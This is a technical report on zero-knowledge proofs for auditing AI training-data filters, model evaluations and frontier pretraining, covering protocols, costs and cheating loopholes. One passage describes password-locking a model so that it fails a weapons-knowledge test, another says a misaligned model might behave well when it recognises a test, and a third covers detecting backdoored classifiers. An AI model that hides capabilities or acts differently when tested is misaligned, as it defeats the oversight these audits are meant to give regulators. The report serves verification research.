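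The developer also has to see F to run it, so the auditor cannot keep a sensitive blocklist secret. The answers can reveal too much about the corpus, since an auditor could ask whether it contains a particular sentence and then ask about thousands more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a developer may refuse an audit that exposes its data, so the developer and auditor would need to agree on which functions are acceptable.

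The closest test to a hazard filter was a copyright audit of a flower dataset with 1,020 training images. A neural network extracted features from every image, and these were compared in the proof with those of a copyright holder's work. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, a billion documents would cost about $100 million. The earlier estimate, which assumed newer methods, was $29 million for running ModernBERT-Large over a trillion tokens, or 820 million documents.

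Proving one training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds for a standard MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, depending on numerical precision. Each proof was about 9 kB and took 10 milliseconds to check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving a whole fine-tuning run could cost as little as $282 with accuracy within 1% of normal. They ran the training but extrapolated the proof cost from smaller measurements.

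### Shuffling, packing and repeated epochs

Because training will use the whole corpus, the developer can shuffle R once, commit to the shuffled version and read it in order instead of looking up each document separately. A batch of 1,024 documents is then a block of neighbouring leaves. Combining these leaves into one node takes 1,023 hashes and connecting that node to the root takes 20 more, compared with about 30,700 for separate paths.

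The developer has to prove that shuffling neither added nor removed anything. Suppose the document hashes are 3, 5 and 8 before the shuffle and 8, 3 and 5 after it. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the developer adds it to each hash and multiplies the sums within each list. Both lists give 13 × 15 × 18 = 3,510. If the developer had replaced the 8 with a 9, the second list would give 3,705. The same proof can drop the "removed" markers, which closes the gaps in the retained tree without revealing where they were.

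Developers usually pack training data by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into equal lengths, to limit padding. Packing complicates the proof because a training sequence is then no longer a single document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* avoids the issue by padding every example to 2,048 tokens. A packed sequence of that length would contain text from about 2.7 documents on average, and the proof would have to hash some documents again for each sequence that contains part of them.

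Proving the packing once is simpler. A zkVM program can read the shuffled documents, join them and output the root of a new tree whose leaves are packed sequences. This would probably take about as much computation as proving the keyword search. The training proof then refers only to the new tree.

The packing rule must keep each document whole, cutting it only where a sequence is full. If the developer could take fragments from anywhere, it could assemble a recipe for a weapon from the words of harmless documents. Every fragment would come from the retained corpus R, but the classifier would never have evaluated the recipe.

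Membership proofs also don't limit repetition. A dishonest developer could find a thousand documents that scored just below the threshold and train on each ten thousand times, and every membership proof would still be valid. A fresh shuffle for each epoch prevents this, because each document then appears in it exactly once. Honest developers often repeat data too, usually their best. They can put it in a separate tree and state in advance how many times they will use it.

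## Certifying the finished model instead of the training run

Proving every gradient step of a frontier run would take far more compute than the run itself, so some researchers instead prove a fact about the finished weights. The compute needed for such a proof does not grow with the length of the run. None of these proofs shows which data a developer trained on, but one kind could show that a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which may matter more to a regulator.

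### Committing first and testing afterwards

A developer can prove that a secret model reaches a certain score on a public benchmark, as *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) demonstrated. But a developer that knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer them. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, prevents this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, meaning the score to be computed, and the range of scores it will accept.
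2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on these texts and proves the score.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot change them after seeing the texts. The proof itself works much as in zkLLM.

The default score is the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, with an average of 1.46. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. The auditor could instead ask for the score on a set of labelled questions, or for the loss on a single text that it suspects the model has memorised. Only the last part of the proof depends on which score is used.

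For a 512-token text on one A100, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network a hundredth the size of these smaller models, but the comparison favors zkLLMPoT because it doesn't prove any training steps. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT proves only inference, with the steps done in a carefully chosen order.

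These times come from the same summed benchmarks on synthetic inputs as the earlier filter estimates, and they exclude the time needed to commit to intermediate values. A text of 512 tokens is also only about a page long.

Suppose a developer uses this protocol to prove that its model has a high loss on virology protocols. The auditor then knows that the model predicts such text badly, but not whether it was trained on that text. The model may have been too small to learn much from the text, or the developer may have trained the model to forget it afterwards.

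A high loss is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *zkLLMPoT* cites an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the model gave the correct token about 40% more probability on average. To detect a difference of that size, the auditor would need to know the loss of the same model trained without the extra text, and only the developer could train that model. The protocol can compare two committed models, so a developer could at least prove that its new model predicts virology protocols no better than an older one that the regulator considers safe.

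### Closeness to the best possible model

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove a relation between the finished model and a committed dataset. They did this partly because a developer that chooses its own random seed can train many models, keep the one it likes best and still produce a valid proof of training for it. To measure the effect, they trained simple classifiers with 1,000 different seeds. On one dataset, 13.5% of the original model's confident predictions flipped under at least one of the seeds.

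Their alternative applies to models whose loss is strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl. A bowl has a single lowest point, w*, which is the best possible model for that dataset. The developer proves that its own model w lies within a small distance ε of this point by showing that

‖∇L(w)‖ / λ ≤ ε

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss at w, and λ is the strength of regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. The slope is zero at the minimum, and the penalty ensures that it grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from there. A small slope at w therefore shows that w is close to the minimum, even if the minimum's location is unknown.

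For example, a model with one weight might have a loss of (w − 3)² + w², where the second term is the penalty and λ is 2. At w = 1.6 the slope is 0.4, and dividing it by λ shows that the best weight is at most 0.2 away. The best weight is 1.5, which is 0.1 away. The proof also tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number it computes, so rounding can make the proved distance too large but never too small.

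Tan and colleagues tested the method on datasets of 30,000 to a million records. The proofs took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours, and every proved distance was below 0.01. They sampled 1,000 models within that distance of the best one, and none reversed any of the best model's confident predictions. The method needed up to 246 times fewer Boolean gates than proving 1,000 passes through the data, but only about four times fewer multiplications in an arithmetic circuit. Provers for language models use arithmetic circuits, so the fourfold reduction is the more relevant figure. One party also had to send between 4 and 203 GB, so the proofs were not succinct.

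The method works for logistic regression and support vector machines, which are both simple classifiers. It does not apply directly to large language models, whose loss has many low points. A slope near zero shows only that the model is at a flat point of the loss, and a very different model could be at another point that is equally flat. Developers also usually stop training well before the model reaches any low point.

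The computational savings would mostly disappear too. Calculating the slope takes a forward and a backward pass over every document in the dataset. That saves a lot of work when it replaces 1,000 passes, but developers often train large language models on most of their data only once or a few times. For a single pass, proving the slope over the retained corpus would take about as much work as proving the training run.

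Even for a simple classifier, proving that the model is close to the optimum on the retained corpus R does not prove that it was trained only on R. A developer could train on a hidden folder first and then on R until the model came within ε of the best one. The proof would still be valid, but it would also guarantee that the folder had left almost no trace in the weights, which for safety is nearly as good as never having used it. The proof would not guarantee this for a language model, because the loss has many minima and the folder could influence which one the model ends up near.

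Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, have since developed a test for neural networks in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They apply a few extra training steps to the finished model and, at each step, measure its sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Sharpness fluctuates more in a flawed model than in a sound one. An image classifier with a backdoor, planted by altering 1% of its training images, scored 16 times as high on this measure as a clean classifier with the same accuracy.

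Proving five of these steps for VGG-11, the network used to test Kaizen, would take an estimated 89 minutes. Proving the whole training run of 150 passes would take 118,671 hours. Both figures are extrapolations from Kaizen's timings.

This method is promising as a check on a model's quality but weak as a check on its data. A model could learn a nerve-agent recipe from a hidden folder without fitting the retained corpus any worse, and its sharpness might then look normal. Tan and colleagues accept that some kinds of tampering cannot be detected from the model and its training data alone, and they assume that the committed dataset is authentic.

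### Binding a model to a signed dataset

*ZKPROV* tries to link a model to its data without proving any of the training. In its main example, a hospital signs a description of a dataset, including the root of a hash tree, and a company fine-tunes a language model on that data. With every answer, the company sends a proof that it holds a valid signature and has correctly computed a "binding value" for each layer of the model. It computes this value by multiplying the change in each weight during fine-tuning by a number derived from secret values in its commitments to the signature and the description, then adding up the results.

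Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by 0.2 and −0.1, and the derived numbers are 3 and 5. The binding value is 3 × 0.2 + 5 × (−0.1) = 0.1. If the company had trained on stolen records instead, the changes might have been 0.7 and 0.4, and the binding value 4.1. The company could prove that value just as easily, because the verifier cannot know what value the hospital's data should have produced.

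The guarantee therefore depends on the hospital being honest about the dataset and the company being honest about having used it. The paper's formal definition of soundness covers only one kind of cheating, a proof that contains a signature the hospital never issued. *ZKPROV* also claims that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the data, but nothing in the protocol supports this claim. The proof also does not show that the model wrote the answer. The paper suggests adding Kaizen for training and another system for inference, which would bring back most of the computational overhead that *ZKPROV* set out to avoid.

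The reported speeds are also doubtful. Proofs took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, but the same three times appear both for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers and for tests with one, two and three datasets. A separate comparison lists 122 seconds.

For the filtering claim, a regulator could sign the root of R after checking the filter proof. *ZKPROV* would then show that the developer holds a signed, filtered corpus, but the developer could still have trained on other data.

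### Testing for ignorance

These methods don't establish a model's history, but that may not matter much for safety. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data hoping to get a model that durably lacks dangerous knowledge, and a proof of filtering is only indirect evidence of that. Even with a perfect classifier, the model may have pieced together dangerous facts from harmless documents.

A developer can also restore the filtered knowledge after pretraining. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, and they found that retraining a filtered model on the removed material would be reasonably efficient for its developer. If the developer then released the retrained model to the public by mistake, every proof about its pretraining would still be valid, but a test of the released weights could catch the error.

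In such a test, a regulator's experts might write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions about biological weapons and another 1,000 about ordinary biology. The developer would commit to the weights it plans to release, then receive the questions and prove both scores. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish a score of 40% from one of 30%, which is roughly the difference that filtering made in Deep Ignorance. With 100 questions, the margin would be more than nine points.

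The proof would cost far less than paying the experts. At 131 seconds per question, proving the 1,000 weapons answers of a 13-billion-parameter model would take 36 GPU-hours, or about $73. At FlashProve's rate, proving as many answers from a 401-billion-parameter model would take little more than one GPU-hour, assuming 512 tokens per question.

The regulator could also question the model through its ordinary interface without a proof. A proof would show that the answers came from the committed weights and not from a weaker model the developer swapped in for the test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* proposes checking for the same weights again when the model serves users. A proof could also convince another government that never had access to the model.

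The main difficulty is that a model can fail the test even if it has the knowledge being tested. Committing to the model before the test stops a developer from inflating its score, but here the developer wants a low score and can get one without knowing the questions. It could train the model to answer any question about weapons wrongly unless the prompt contains a password. The model would then fail the test and do well on ordinary biology, just like a model trained on filtered data, and the proof would still be valid.

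A tougher test would fine-tune the model before questioning it. The regulator would supply some biology text, and the developer would prove that it ran a short LoRA fine-tune on that text, then prove the resulting model's score. A little fine-tuning usually brings out knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answers, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge has to be taught it. At VeriLoRA's slowest speed, 1,000 steps would take 69 GPU-hours, or about $140. Nobody seems to have combined the two proofs, but both exist separately for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

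The developer would see the regulator's questions during the test, so they would be of little use for testing its next model. Anyone checking the proof would also need the questions, and publishing detailed questions about weapons could be dangerous. A developer that fails could adjust the model and retry until it passes by luck, so the regulator should record every attempt and write new questions each time.

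A test also covers only the subjects its designers thought of, while a filter can remove a whole field from the training data. Rathi and Radford expect that filtering could also reduce the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. In that case, proof of what data it was trained on would be more useful than a good score.

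## A 2026 design for proving frontier pretraining by sampling

A developer could commit to a whole training run as it happens and later prove only the pieces that an auditor picks at random. Testing the finished model cannot show what data the developer used, and proving every training step would cost at least 40 times as much as a frontier run. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that the sampling approach would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. An earlier analysis had put the overhead of such proofs at a factor of about 500,000. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months.

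Nobody has built the system yet. The design covers dense pretraining, in which every token uses all of the model's weights. The cost figures are for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, and assume a training budget of $100 million.

### Committing to the run

Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights )

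The symbol ‖ means joining values end to end. For a filtering claim, the dataset root would be the root of the retained corpus R. The specification describes one training step completely, including the size of every layer, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the optimiser and the seed for shuffling the data. The zkVM runs a public checking program that reads the specification as a secret input, so the auditor learns only the number of layers and the model's approximate size, whereas most proof systems reveal the model's architecture.

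The first proof, called the "genesis proof," ties the specification to the software the developer actually runs. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that step. This does not show that the starting weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the origin of the weights to a later version, so the hidden-folder loophole in the starting weights remains open.

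During training, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the output of attention. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so it cannot go back and rewrite an earlier step. The auditor chooses and commits to a secret random seed before training, but reveals it only after signing the last link of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the auditor will check.

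To answer a challenge, the developer needs the weights from the chosen step. Each copy of the weights is 810 GB, so saving 100 steps would take 81 TB and saving a run of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Instead of saving every step, the developer could rerun steps from occasional checkpoints, as in a full proof of training. Including the optimiser's state and full-precision weights would make each copy about six times as large.

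### Making GPUs repeat themselves

Rerunning a step is useful only if it gives exactly the same numbers, and on GPUs it normally doesn't. GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which can change the order of additions, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

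Developers can choose software that always adds in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much this slowed the training of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s:

| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 532 ms | 540 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999 ms | 1,038 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,130 ms | 1,222 ms | 8.2% |

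Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass through attention, which takes 23 to 82% longer in repeatable mode. The slowdown grows with sequence length, so it can exceed 8.2%.

The 405-billion-parameter estimate reuses these percentages, but developers of large models often split single matrix products across the GPUs in one machine, which the test did not do. To get the same result every time they combine the pieces, the GPUs lose 64 to 89% of their communication bandwidth once the pieces exceed 128 MB. That could make each training step 6 to 10% longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the real effect to be small, because GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time, and they propose custom software to remove it, but they have tested neither the size of the effect nor the software.

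### Recording the network traffic

The developer produces all the hashes described so far, so it could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore attaches a passive network tap to the cables between the machines and has it hash everything that passes. If a sampled number crossed the network, the developer must prove that the number is the same in the data it hashed and the data the tap hashed. The auditor can also count the exchanges between machines, which would reveal extra training steps.

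The tap does not record data that stays inside a machine, where GPUs communicate over their own links. A weaker version of the design replaces the tap with signed software on the developer's network cards. That would be quicker to deploy, but the auditor would have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

The developer uses Poseidon to hash the values that it will often open in proofs, because Poseidon takes about 75 constraints per hash and SHA-256 takes about 7,500. The tap uses SHA-256 because Poseidon is far too slow for a device that has to keep up with a cluster's network.

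### Checking one number at a time

After a challenge, the developer reruns the chosen step on its GPUs and passes the results to the checking program. The program doesn't run the step again. For a matrix product A × B = C, it checks a random sample of the entries in C. For the entry in row 5 and column 9, say, the developer proves that:

1. row 5 of A, column 9 of B and the entry itself all belong to the committed tables
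2. multiplying the row by the column, in the committed order and with the GPU's rounding, gives exactly that entry.

The second part needs a new precompile because zkVMs work with whole numbers. The precompile splits each floating-point number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all of which are whole numbers. For example, with two-digit numbers, 2.4 × 3.1 rounds to 7.4. The developer proves this by showing that 24 × 31 = 744 = 74 × 10 + 4, and that the remainder is less than 5.

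The design assumes that the GPUs multiply 16-bit BF16 numbers and add the products in 32 bits. One multiplication and addition then takes about 90 constraints, so an entry with 16,384 terms takes about 1.5 million. Activation functions are easier to prove because a BF16 number has only 65,536 possible values, so one table can list the GPU's exact output for each.

The circuit has to match the chip's arithmetic exactly, or an honest developer will fail the audit. The 90-constraint estimate assumes standard rounding after every addition, but each type of GPU groups and rounds its additions differently. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) notes that vendors use the same format for the running total in BF16 arithmetic but do not produce identical results. Engineers would currently have to write a separate circuit by hand for each type of chip.

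### Why sumcheck fails on rounded sums

Sumcheck verifies a whole matrix product at once by combining its rows and columns with random weights, but rounding breaks this check. Suppose a GPU keeps two significant digits and the exact entries in one column of the product C are 123 and 144. The GPU stores 120 and 140. If the verifier combines the two rows by adding them, the stored entries give 260. Adding the rows of A first and then multiplying gives 267, which rounds to 270. The results disagree, so the verifier rejects an honest developer.

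Allowing a small difference doesn't help in a finite field. The random weights are huge and the products wrap around, so a rounding error of 3 can turn into any number. Converting all the floating-point numbers to exact integers would make them too big for the zkVM's 31-bit field, so each operation would take about 121 times as much work. The developer would still have to prove every rounding separately.

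Cryptographers have begun to develop a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025), Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues replace the finite field with real or complex numbers, where a small error can stay small, and let the verifier accept answers that are nearly right. A dishonest developer could then shrink a large error slightly in each round until it passes. They prove that this rarely succeeds if the original error is above a threshold, but the threshold grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and a sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds.

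*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends the method from single sums to whole circuits and adds a zero-knowledge version. The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. Neither paper tests the method on a neural network.

Approximate sumcheck also shows only that a result is close to the exact answer, not that it equals what the GPU computed. Like any other tolerance in a proof of training, this leaves room for small, repeated changes to the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still hope to build on the method, since a shortcut of this kind could reduce the computation their proofs require by a factor of 10 to 100.

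Integer arithmetic would avoid the problem. According to the paper, ordinary sumcheck-style checks would work if developers trained in 8-bit integers, which no frontier developer does. One concern is accuracy. When Solberg converted a finished 32-billion-parameter model to integers, its top prediction matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity rose by 8.3%. Nobody knows whether a frontier model trained in integers from the start would lose more or less accuracy.

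Methods for checking native arithmetic are more advanced for inference than for training. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for models served in ordinary BF16 or 8-bit formats, without changes to the serving software. In calibration on five models, the checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. But FlashProve-Next does not cover training, and the zero-knowledge argument for its fastest version is incomplete.

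### What sampling catches

If a fraction f of the entries in a table are wrong and the auditor checks k random entries, the chance of missing every wrong one is

(1 − f)ᵏ

For f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is about 10⁻²⁰. At f = 0.1%, the auditor needs 46,052 samples for the same assurance.

The guarantee is weaker for attention. GPUs compute attention scores in a fused operation that never writes them to main memory, so the developer cannot commit to them and has to recompute each sampled output from the whole sequence. To limit the work, the design checks only 500 attention outputs. If 1% of all attention outputs were wrong, the auditor would miss the problem about 0.7% of the time.

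If only a few entries are wrong, sampling will usually miss them. A table for 2,048 tokens has 33.5 million entries, and if 100 of them are wrong, 4,605 samples have about a 1.4% chance of including one.

The auditor also checks only some of the steps. For a run of 100,000 steps, full audits of randomly chosen steps would give these results, if each audit always recognised a bad step:

| Steps audited | Cost | Chance of catching a developer that cheats in 1% of steps | Chance of catching one bad step |
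|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $140,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 500 | $7 million | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | $14 million | 99.996% | 1% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their guarantee "detection-grade" for this reason. It should deter a developer from cheating on a large scale, but its soundness is far weaker than that of an ordinary zero-knowledge proof.

### What the audits would cost

Checking 4,605 entries of each matrix product in the forward and backward passes takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ constraints per layer. The model has 126 layers, so a full training step takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At a million constraints per second per GPU, proving the step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000.

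An auditor could keep the bill down by mostly asking for smaller proofs. The suggested mix costs $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget:

| What the developer proves | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $140,000 |

The headline overhead of 2 to 10% covers only the extra work during training. Repeatable arithmetic adds 1.6 to 8.2% and hashing adds another 0.5 to 1.5%. Including the suggested mix barely changes the total, but 500 to 1,000 full-step audits would raise it to between 9 and 24%.

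Only the overhead of repeatable arithmetic was measured in an end-to-end training test, on a much smaller model. The hashing figure assumes better software than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe; their version adds 1.6 to 3.3%. The proving figures are all calculated. The count of 90 constraints could be from 50 to 150, and at 150 a full step would take almost 12 hours. The assumed proving speed may also be optimistic.

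The calculations also seem to leave out some of the hashing. They include about six Merkle paths per sampled entry, which make up less than 0.1% of the constraints. But the proof must hash a full row and a full column, 32,768 numbers in total, to connect them to the commitments. If each hash takes in eight numbers, this would increase the number of constraints by about a fifth.

A larger gap is that the estimate counts only 2,048 tokens, while each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million per batch over 100,000 steps. Proving 4,605 entries of every full gradient would take over 2,000 times as many constraints as the published estimate, at a cost of about $30 million for a single step. The developer could instead commit to partial sums over small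 groups of tokens and let the auditor sample among the groups. That would lower the cost, but each audit would cover only a tiny part of the batch.

### Sampling the training data

The design also lets a developer make promises about the run before it starts, such as a limit on total computing power. One kind of promise concerns data: that the share of the dataset flagged by a public classifier is below some threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the method in a single footnote. The auditor draws random documents, and the developer proves that they belong to the committed dataset and runs the classifier on them inside the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives an upper limit for the whole dataset. If a share q of n sampled documents is flagged, the true share is, with 99% confidence, at most

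q + √( ln(100) / 2n )

If the auditor draws 10,000 documents and the classifier flags none, the limit is 1.5%. That is weak for a hazard filter, because more than 12 million of the 820 million documents in the trillion-token corpus from the earlier estimates could still be dangerous.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare events because it makes no use of their rarity. When the classifier flags nothing, the auditor can use the formula (1 − f)ⁿ instead, which needs far fewer samples:

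| Share of hazardous documents | Samples for a 99% chance of drawing at least one | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |

The last figure far exceeds the number of documents in the corpus. Even the better formula requires 4.6 million samples to find hazards that occur in one in a million documents. At that rate, the corpus would contain 820 hazardous documents, which could easily include complete instructions for a weapon.

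Whether 4.6 million samples are affordable depends on the prover. With the specialised provers from the earlier estimates, scoring that many documents with ModernBERT-Large would cost between $28,000 and $163,000. The floating-point precompile would be far too expensive, at about $24,000 for a complete proof of one document, because ModernBERT-Large needs nearly 500 billion multiplications for an average document and each takes 90 constraints. A developer using this design should therefore run an integer classifier and prove it separately. If the classifier is only a keyword search, the developer has little reason to sample, because it can afford to prove the search over the whole corpus.

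The published cost estimates don't include the classifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say only that claims about data content need denser sampling than claims about computing power. Exceeding a compute limit leaves obvious traces, such as extra steps on the network, so auditing that limit might cost $15,000 to $25,000. Because dangerous text in a committed dataset leaves no such traces, they estimate that auditing data content would take closer to 500 challenges. They price 500 to 1,000 challenges at $7 million to $14 million.

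Sampling also limits how well the auditor can check that training used the committed documents. If a developer secretly trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training inputs catch it with probability

1 − α⁻Q

Seven checks give the auditor a 99% chance of catching a developer that secretly doubled its data, and 49 are enough if it added a tenth. For the same chance of finding a hidden folder that makes up a millionth of the training text, the auditor again needs about 4.6 million checks. Each check takes fairly little computation, because it mostly involves Merkle paths, but the suggested mix of challenges provides far fewer.

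### Open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider proving backpropagation the riskiest. Kaizen, zkDL and VeriLoRA prove backward passes in integer arithmetic, but nobody has proved one for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The first goal is to prove gradients that exactly match the GPU's for a transformer with a million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-2. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

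The design also depends on solving two engineering problems. The first is making the backward pass through attention repeatable with less than 5% overhead. The second is matching network traffic to the numbers in the model, which is hard because the software that moves data between GPUs splits the tables and partly adds them up before sending them. The format of this traffic also changes with the software's settings and has no stable public description.

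Faulty chips could make honest developers fail the audit. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and a run of this size would have roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, about 1 to 10 will contain an error that the developer cannot reproduce. If the auditor forgives these failures, a dishonest developer could blame a failed check on faulty chips, and nobody has a reliable way to tell hardware errors from cheating.

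The base design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after pretraining, and training spread over several data centres. These are serious omissions, since many frontier models are mixture-of-experts models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think support for each can be added without redesigning the system from scratch.

Detailed published responses to the design are hard to find. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that also relies on network taps and random samples from records the developer has already committed to. But that system would normally rerun the samples on isolated machines, and the paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

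Wang is continuing the theoretical work with a grant, described in Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026). The first goal is to prove limits on the computing power used for pretraining, not claims about data. According to the proposal, if the project fails, the most likely reason is that it will find only secure protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that attackers can break.

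## When a short proof is enough and when it must also hide the data

The label "zk" covers two separate properties of a proof, being quick to check and hiding the data. On the available figures, most of the overhead comes from making the proof quick to check, and hiding the data seems to add only a few per cent. A developer that lets a regulator read its corpus therefore saves little by switching to a proof that doesn't hide the data. It saves far more by dropping the proof and letting the regulator rerun the work.

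### What each verifier needs

A regulator that is allowed to read the corpus can check the filter without a proof system. The developer hands over the documents, the filter and the secret random numbers in the Merkle trees. The regulator runs the filter, computes the root of the retained corpus and compares it with the published one. If the classifier uses integer arithmetic, both sides get identical scores. At the rates estimated for Deep Ignorance, rerunning the filter would cost between $140 and $10,000 per trillion tokens, or at most $500,000 for a corpus of 50 trillion. Proving the classifier's scores would cost about $2.4 million per trillion.

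Most regulators could afford to rerun a filter, so a short proof that does not hide the data has few uses for filtering. It makes more sense for training, which a regulator probably could not afford to repeat. The regulator would have to keep the proof confidential, because anyone who obtained a copy could learn something about the data.

The public needs a short proof because few people own a GPU cluster. The proof must also be zero-knowledge because the corpus may contain personal data, copyrighted text and the dangerous documents the filter is meant to remove.

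A developer may also want to hide the filter itself from a rival state. The rival could learn from the blocklist which topics the developer's experts consider dangerous, and the classifier's architecture may be a trade secret. The developer can treat both as secret inputs to a general checking program, as in the sampling design for frontier training. But the rival then learns only that some committed filter ran. If the filter's threshold were impossibly high, it would remove nothing and the proof would still be valid, so the rival would need to test the committed filter on its own labelled documents.

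### How a proof hides its data

In the earlier matrix example, the developer sent the polynomial 70 + 24k + 2k². The 70 was the product of two secret numbers, 7 and 10, so even this short message leaked information. a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, from the venture firm behind Jolt, explains how Jolt now prevents such leaks:

1. The developer sends hiding commitments to 70, 24 and 2 instead of the numbers.
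2. The verifier can no longer check the numbers directly, so the developer writes the verifier's checks as a small set of constraints.
3. The developer makes up a random solution to the same constraints and folds it into the real one. If the random solution has 61 where the real one has 24, and the random challenge is 3, the folded value is 24 + 3 × 61 = 207, or 13 modulo 97.
4. The developer proves that the folded solution satisfies the folded constraints.

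The 13 reveals nothing about the 24, because the verifier doesn't know the 61. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to neural networks in *Jolt Atlas* and note that the extra constraints grow only with the logarithm of the size of the original computation.

a16z crypto reports that hiding made Jolt's proofs about 3 KB longer and took essentially no extra proving time, but it publishes no benchmarks. Benno and colleagues proved GPT-2 in about 38 seconds on a laptop. The stages they list account for all of that time without any entry for hiding, so either it took almost no time or the benchmark left it out.

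Hash-based systems such as RISC Zero need a different method. They turn each column of the execution trace into a polynomial, and the verifier asks for its value at a few random points. Suppose a column contains 7 and 8, at positions 0 and 1. The polynomial is 7 + X, and its value at X = 4 is 11, which gives the verifier an equation about the secret column. The developer can instead pick a random r and use

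7 + X + r × X(X − 1)

The last term is zero at positions 0 and 1, so the column stays the same. At X = 4 the value becomes 11 + 12r, which could be any number in the field. The developer needs enough random numbers to cover every value it opens.

Haböck and Al Kindi (2024), in *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*, show that this is not quite enough. (STARKs are a common type of hash-based proof.) Later steps of the proof repeatedly fold the polynomials in half, which also halves the randomness, so the developer must add a separate random polynomial before the folding starts. They calculate that hiding multiplies the arithmetic for a column of n rows by roughly

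1 + 4 / (3 log₂ n)

For a million rows, that is an increase of about 7%, and the work of hashing hardly changes. A 7% increase would add roughly $800 to $2,600 to the cost of the zkVM part of the trillion-token filter proof. These figures are calculated, not measured, but a comparison of whole systems also suggests that secrecy adds only modest overhead. Sable, which hides nothing, has an overhead of 41 to 50 times, while FlashProve, which hides the weights, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Even if secrecy explained the entire difference, it would only about double the overhead, and the two systems also differ in their models, GPUs and proof methods.

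The older way to hide data is wrapping, in which a zero-knowledge system is used to prove that the original proof passed verification. a16z crypto says this takes a lot of computation, but the developer has to wrap only one proof for the filter. It merges the 800,000 job proofs on its own machines and publishes only the final proof, so the others don't have to hide the data.

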